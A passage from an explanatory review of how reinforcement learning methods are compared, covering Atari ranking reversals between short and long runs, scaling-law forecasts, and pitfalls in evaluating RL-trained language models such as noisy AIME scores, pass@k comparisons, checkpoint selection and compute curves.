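| 1 million | 132,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 million | 10.3 million | 2.0 million |

The small model is ahead until about 580,000 episodes and behind after that. A similar crossover could plausibly explain the Beam Rider results, if the linear method's features were easier to learn with but less able to represent good play.

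The theorem, however, compares two classes of problems, one for each combination of $d$ and $I$, rather than two agents on one task. At the smaller budget, some algorithm has low regret on every problem in the small-model class, while every algorithm has higher regret on at least one problem in the large-model class. At the larger budget, the roles of the two classes are reversed. In the example, the gap is a factor of at least 2.4 up to 100,000 episodes and at least 10 beyond 100 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

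The difficult problem in one class may not appear in the other. If every walker can finish any path in a park within an hour, and some path in the mountains takes every walker at least three, we still don't know which of two walkers would be faster on a given path. Korkmaz answers that all the problems have the same transitions between situations, apart from the names of the situations and actions, so the classes can stand for one environment seen through models of different sizes. But the rewards can still differ, and different rewards make a different task. To prove that two algorithms swap places, the theorem would have to fix both the transitions and the rewards, then bound the regret of both algorithms on that one problem at both budgets.

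The formula still makes such reversals plausible, and the Atari scores show that they happen. But neither the formula nor the scores support Korkmaz's stronger claim that long-run performance "is neither indicative nor carries any relevant information" about performance with little data. In the benchmark by Machado and colleagues, DQN was ahead at 10 million frames in 10 of the 30 games where it led at the end, but in only one of the 29 games it lost. Late results there carried some information about early ones, though 10 million frames is a much larger budget than Korkmaz's.

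### Forecasting from small runs

If learning follows a regular pattern, a researcher may be able to predict that one method will overtake another before doing the long run. Developers of language models often forecast large training runs from small ones, although rankings sometimes reverse in reinforcement learning for language models too. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) looked for similar patterns in methods that learn to predict future reward. They tested three of these methods, SAC, BRO and PQL, on simulated control tasks.

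Their first law gives the number of environment steps $D$ that an algorithm needs to reach a chosen score when its replay ratio is $\sigma$:

$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D_{\min}$ is the experience the task requires however many updates the agent makes. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how much the extra updates help, and the researcher estimates all three from small runs. The second law gives the computation:

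$$C(\sigma) \approx 10\,N\,B(\sigma)\,\sigma\,D(\sigma)$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $B(\sigma)$ is the best number of stored steps to use in each update. Together, the laws show how much computation it takes to save a given amount of experience. Rybkin and colleagues report that laws fitted to small runs correctly predicted needs at larger amounts of data and computation.

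These laws describe one algorithm at a time, so they don't imply that a ranking will hold. They could help predict when it won't. Suppose a researcher fits the first law to two invented algorithms, using runs with one, two and four updates per step, and finds $\alpha = 0.5$ for both:

| Updates per step | Steps needed by X | Steps needed by Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 441,000 | 736,000 |
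| 4 | 400,000 | 550,000 |
| 16 (predicted) | 350,000 | 325,000 |

X is clearly ahead in all three tests, but the fitted curves predict that Y will overtake it at about 12 updates per step. This prediction depends heavily on $D_{\min}$, which is 300,000 for X and 100,000 for Y. A small error in either value would change where the curves cross, and $D_{\min}$ is hard to estimate from runs with few updates because the other term in the curve is still large.

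Rybkin and colleagues apply the same idea to the settings. The best learning rate and number of stored steps per update fall as the replay ratio rises, and the best replay ratio itself follows a power law in the total budget:

$$\sigma^*(F) \approx \left(\frac{\beta_\sigma}{F}\right)^{\alpha_\sigma}, \qquad F = C + \delta D$$

where $\delta$ converts environment steps into the same units as computation, such as hours or dollars, and $\beta_\sigma$ and $\alpha_\sigma$ are two more fitted constants. So even for one algorithm, a replay ratio that is best in a small run may be wrong for a large one. The researcher has to carry over the trend, not the value. The SimPLe team did roughly the opposite when it tuned Rainbow on runs ten times as long as the ones it wanted to compare.

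Some early rankings hold without any of these corrections. For example, MR.Q kept its lead over Newt when the runs grew from 10 million to 50 million steps. But that is only a fivefold increase in experience, and going from Atari 100k to 200 million frames is a 500-fold increase.

### An experiment that could settle it

The evidence so far doesn't separate two possible causes of a reversal, the amount of experience and the settings. Korkmaz changed both between the short and long runs. Machado and colleagues kept the settings fixed, but those settings came from longer runs. A decisive experiment would vary the settings and the amount of experience separately.

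An experiment could tune the dueling network, C51, IQN, Rainbow and the linear method twice each, once for 100,000 steps and once for 10 million. Every method would get the same number of tuning trials. The tuning should use different games from the final comparison, as Machado and colleagues recommend, so that no method's settings are fitted to the test games. Both versions of each method would then train for 10 million steps, with ten runs per game and scores recorded throughout.

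The researchers would also need to know how often the leader changes by chance. They could split the ten runs into two groups of five and compare the rankings at the same budget. Suppose the leader differs between the groups in 10% of games. If it differs between the short and long budgets in 12% of games, the ranking has essentially held, but if it differs in 40%, the ranking has not. The researchers could also fit scaling laws to the short runs and, before starting the long runs, publish forecasts of where one algorithm will overtake another.

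On 26 games, the final runs would take 26 billion steps. Kaiser and colleagues measured about 0.4 milliseconds per step for the Atari emulator, so running the games alone would keep one processor busy for about four months. The learning updates would take much longer, but researchers have already run large experiments of this kind. In 2024, Obando-Ceron and colleagues completed 108,000 runs to study 12 kinds of settings. They trained two agents designed for Atari 100k, including van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow, for both 100,000 steps and 10 million steps (40 million frames).

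They also devised a score for how much a ranking changes. For each value of a setting, they take the difference between its best and worst ranks across the budgets and divide it by the largest possible difference. They then average the results. If three learning rates rank first, second and third in short runs but third, second and first in long ones, the differences are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing each by 2 and averaging gives a score of 0.67. If the order doesn't change, the score is 0.

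The same calculation would work for ranking algorithms, provided there are enough runs to separate them at each budget. Values whose results overlap share an average rank. If there are so few runs that all the results overlap, all the values tie at both budgets and the score is 0, the same as if the ranking had held perfectly.

Those runs would make the case of the dueling network fairly easy to decide. If it still leads C51 and IQN at 100,000 steps when each method has its own tuned settings, and trails them at 10 million, then the change in ranking comes from the algorithms themselves. If its early lead disappears after tuning, Korkmaz's table mostly shows the effect of running seven methods with settings chosen for one of them.

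## Peak accuracy and training cost in reinforcement learning for language models

Atari runs of 100,000 steps are short enough to repeat many times. A large run on a language model can take 100,000 hours of processor time, so developers usually do it once and choose the method based on smaller runs. Some papers report the finished model's accuracy, and others report how accuracy rises with computation.

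### From a question to an update

Reinforcement learning starts with a model already pretrained on a huge amount of text. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch, a checker scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The updated model then answers the next batch. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming it runs tests.

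GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its weight in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question, although writing the answers took as much computation as usual.

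What counts as a sample is less obvious for language models. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and a whole answer as an episode. Papers may also count updates, questions or GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 16 answers to each of 512 questions in every update, so their 200 updates took about 1.6 million answers of up to 16,384 tokens each. A method that needs half as many answers but makes each one three times as long uses 50% more tokens.

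Generating the model's answers often takes most of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of 70% to over 90%, and found 49% in their own test, or 58% when the answers were longer. Cutting answers short saves time but can slow learning. Wachi and colleagues divide the token limit by the average number of tokens the starting model needs to reach a correct solution. If this ratio is very low, correct answers are too rare to learn from, and if it is very high, each round of training adds little. In their experiments, learning was most efficient at ratios of 1.5 to 2, or a limit of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens for a problem that takes 4,000 on average.

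### The best checkpoint on thirty questions

A company releases one version of a model to all its users, who never see the learning curve, so it has good reason to look for the best checkpoint. But the tests used to find that checkpoint can be very small. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test, has 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

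*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such scores vary. Across 20 seeds, nine models' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A seed here fixes the random choices a trained model makes while writing its answers, so changing it repeats the test but not the training. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, moved some average scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. The paper recommends at least ten seeds for a test this small.

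In a later ten-seed test, a small open model called R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If a developer tested 20 checkpoints exactly as good as this model once each and published the best score, that score would average 37.7%, by the earlier formula for the highest of several draws. None of the nine models that other developers had made by training R1-Distill-1.5B further had a ten-seed average that high. The best of them, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%.

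Retesting the chosen checkpoint with new seeds removes this kind of luck, but the checkpoint may still suit those 30 questions unusually well. New questions are a better check. These are ten-seed averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models trained from it:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
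| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

The two largest gains on the 2024 questions disappear on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, though the scores can't show whether the cause was the choice of checkpoint, the training questions or something else. The 2025 questions are also harder, so a real but modest improvement might not raise the scores.

Some models have probably seen the older tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each question. It still correctly answered 58% of the questions in MATH-500, an older set, but none from AIME 2025. A developer can reduce both problems by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on a newer one.

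### Several attempts at each question

Another way to report a peak is to let the model try each question $k$ times and count the question as solved if any attempt is right. This is *pass@k*. If the model has a chance $p_j$ of answering question $j$ correctly in one attempt, then over $M$ questions

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1 - (1-p_j)^k\right]$$

The true chances are unknown, so researchers usually generate $n$ answers to a question, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ of them drawn without repeats include a right one:

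$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 answers out of 16 are right, the estimate of pass@4 is 0.45.

Pass@k suits a programmer whose tests can pick out the working program. Without such tests, it counts right answers that the user couldn't recognise. It is easy to confuse with *avg@k*, the average accuracy over $k$ attempts, and *maj@k*, the accuracy of the most common answer. Avg@k estimates pass@1 more precisely than a single attempt per problem does.

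Comparing two models at different values of $k$ can show a gain where there is none. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and the starting model answers them correctly 90%, 20% and 1% of the time. Training raises the first two figures to 98% and 60% but lowers the third to 0%.

| Attempts per question | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% |
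| 8 | 64% | 67% |
| 64 | 82% | 67% |

Comparing the trained model's score with eight attempts to the starting model's score with one would show a gain of 30 points. When both models get the same number of attempts, $k$, the gain is 16 points at $k=1$ and 3 at $k=8$, and the trained model is 15 points behind at $k=64$. If training had changed nothing, the unequal comparison would still show a gain of 27 points from the extra attempts.

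Real models often follow the pattern in the first two rows. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. A model with this kind of gain mostly needs fewer attempts to solve the same problems. That helps someone who wants one quick answer, but it doesn't mean the model can solve many new problems.

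When $k$ is very large, results vary by task. Cheng and colleagues found that training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its pass@1 on a puzzle task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, training can shift pass@k in either direction just by making existing strategies more or less common. A higher pass@1024 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a new way to reason.

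### Published scores and retests

Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same checker and matched sampling settings, averaging 32 attempts per question. Three of the models they tested came from R1-Distill-1.5B, and Hochlehnert and colleagues had tested them too. The scores are for AIME 2024:

| Model | Published | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
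| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |

Open-RS3 has the highest published score, but it came last in both retests, and DeepScaleR came first. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the starting model. Open-RS3's published score is 18 points above that, but its retested scores are only one or two points above it. They found that only DeepScaleR, among the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, improved clearly across their tests.

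Retesting doesn't always lower a score. In the full comparison by Tu and colleagues, the published score was higher than the retested one in eight cases and lower in six. They warn that the gaps combine the effects of differences in metric, prompt and number of attempts, so we can't attribute all 16 points that Open-RS3 lost to sampling.

Reinforcement learning looks more effective when it starts from a model with little earlier training in reasoning. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions scored higher, at 82.9%.

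A model's accuracy can also rise because it guesses more often. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. The reasoning model left 103 questions unanswered, compared with 1,136 for the Qwen model, but its accuracy on the questions both models attempted was lower, at 10.0% compared with 12.5%. In the same comparison between two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model left 81 questions unanswered instead of 480, and its accuracy on the questions both attempted was higher, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%.

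Tu and colleagues ask researchers to give every model the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against $k$ for at least three seeds, and report how often each model declines to answer. The plot would let readers choose the value of $k$ that matches their use.

### A ceiling and a speed

Retests show how good a finished model is but say nothing about how much computation its training needed. For that, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy $R$ after computation $C$:

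$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the rise. The formula therefore separates the two quantities in dispute, with $A$ describing asymptotic performance and $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ describing efficiency.

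"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" trained models on mathematics problems and tested them every 100 updates on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, with 16 answers to each. The first comparisons took about 4,000 GPU-hours per run, later ones took 16,000, and the whole study took more than 400,000. The paper combined the best-performing training choices into a method called ScaleRL.

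Two changes to ScaleRL slowed it down at first but raised its ceiling. One let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, and the other used 2,048 answers per update instead of 768. The percentages below, calculated from the fitted values, show how much of its own total gain each version had made:

| Version | Ceiling | At 5,000 GPU-hours | At 20,000 | At 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
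| Standard | 0.610 | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 18% | 75% | 94% |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 21% | 74% | 93% |

Anyone who stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the standard version, which has the lowest ceiling. On Atari, too, the best method after a short run can differ from the best after a long one. The difference of 0.035 is larger than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues allow for chance, although that margin comes from only three runs of the standard version.

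A model that improves quickly early in training can also have a high ceiling. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the compute, and its ceiling was 0.710. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing a training method first for the highest accuracy it can reach and second for its efficiency. This makes sense for a company that plans to train until accuracy levels off. A university group with 5,000 GPU-hours should put efficiency first, and it could use the same fitted curves to choose a method.

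### How far the curve can be extended

The S-shaped curve is most useful if short runs can predict long ones. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

This test was easier than the doubling of GPU-hours suggests. The model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, according to the fitted values, and the second half of the run could add at most about 3 percentage points. Accuracy flattened as forecast, but most of the flattening was already visible in the data from the first half.

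The ceiling is much harder to predict before the curve bends. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, object that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to approach it. They instead fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of computation, and use it only for the early part of training.

An invented case shows the difficulty. Let a model start at 30% with a ceiling of 70%, and set $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=100$ GPU-hours. The researcher has measurements at 50, 100 and 200 GPU-hours:

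| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 400 (predicted) | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| 800 (predicted) | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| 1,600 (predicted) | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Both formulas fit the measurements perfectly. If the computation doubles, their predictions differ by only 1.3 points, which is less than half a question on AIME. The difference reaches 9 points at eight times the computation.

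In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues tried both formulas on two real training runs. They fitted each formula to the first 200 updates, where both matched the results very well, and then continued the runs to 350 updates, almost doubling the computation. After update 200, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics tests but less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their main forecasts on problems from the training collection, so the accuracy of those forecasts may not carry over to other subjects.

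Neither formula predicts a collapse. When Khatri and colleagues trained with a standard version of GRPO, the run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers hit the length limit. The share of answers cut short was a warning sign, and they found that 10% to 15% typically led to instability.

A curve that starts with reinforcement learning also leaves out the computation used in pretraining. Shen and colleagues counted both, using small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. For pass@1 in a model with 20 million weights, the optimal share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. In the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same computation. The best way to divide the budget can therefore depend on the choice of $k$ in pass@$k$.

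### What papers report

Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of first reaching a target quality. This is like steps to threshold, but it measures cost instead of steps. A method can lower this cost by producing answers faster or by needing fewer of them. In September 2026 they compared 80 methods and found that only 12 reported both improvements.

Reporting only the time per update or only the number of updates can mislead, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. Suppose training takes 1,000 updates of ten minutes each, and the model spends seven of those minutes writing answers. A new system halves the writing time by training on answers from slightly out-of-date versions of the model, so each update takes 6.5 minutes. But it needs 1,600 updates to reach the same accuracy, so total training time rises from 167 hours to 173 even though each update is 35%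 shorter.

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked at a narrower group, ten *self-distillation* methods for agents that act over many steps. In these methods, a copy of the model that sees extra information during training, such as hints about useful skills, guides the version that doesn't. The ten methods came from nine papers. Four of the papers analysed training failures, three measured cost, only one repeated its tests, and none did all three.

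They then trained all ten methods and plain GRPO on household tasks, science experiments, web search and online shopping. The four task types and three model sizes gave 12 settings and 132 runs, which used 12,124 GPU-hours. They tested every trained model with eight seeds.

Every method beat GRPO in at least one of the 12 settings, but only PCSD and AgentOPSD had higher averages across all of them, at 54.3 and 51.3 against GRPO's 49.7. PCSD didn't come first in any setting. ICSD beat GRPO in seven settings but averaged only 44.8, partly because one of its shopping agents ended with a success rate of zero.

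When Zhong and colleagues ranked the methods by area under the learning curve, AgentOPSD fell from second to ninth, below GRPO. In one run on household tasks, it reached 60% after 35 updates, scored no more than 4.3% between updates 45 and 70, and recovered to 79.3% by update 100. Anyone who had to stop at update 60 would have needed an earlier checkpoint to get a better score.

Saving checkpoints would have helped in other runs too, since nine of the 132 finished at least 20 points below their peak. One method, OCSD, reached 85.0% on 140 household games after 60 updates but ended at 51.4%, a drop too large to be explained by a lucky test. Zhong and colleagues compared all the methods at update 100, which avoids rewarding lucky peaks but ignores the better agent OCSD had produced earlier. Their final tests used the same tasks as the tests during training, so a fair score for the best checkpoint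 would have required new tasks.

Extra computation often did not improve scores. The ten methods took longer than GRPO in 112 of 120 comparisons, and in 58 of those they also scored lower. When each method was limited to the time GRPO took, AgentOPSD's average on the household tasks dropped from 68.1% to 37.6%, putting it 20 points behind GRPO instead of 10 points ahead.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the tests but trained each method only once in each setting, so the shopping agent that ended at zero may have done so because of a weakness in ICSD or one unlucky run. Ten training runs in every setting would take about 121,000 GPU-hours, somewhat more than the longest ScaleRL run, though on different processors.
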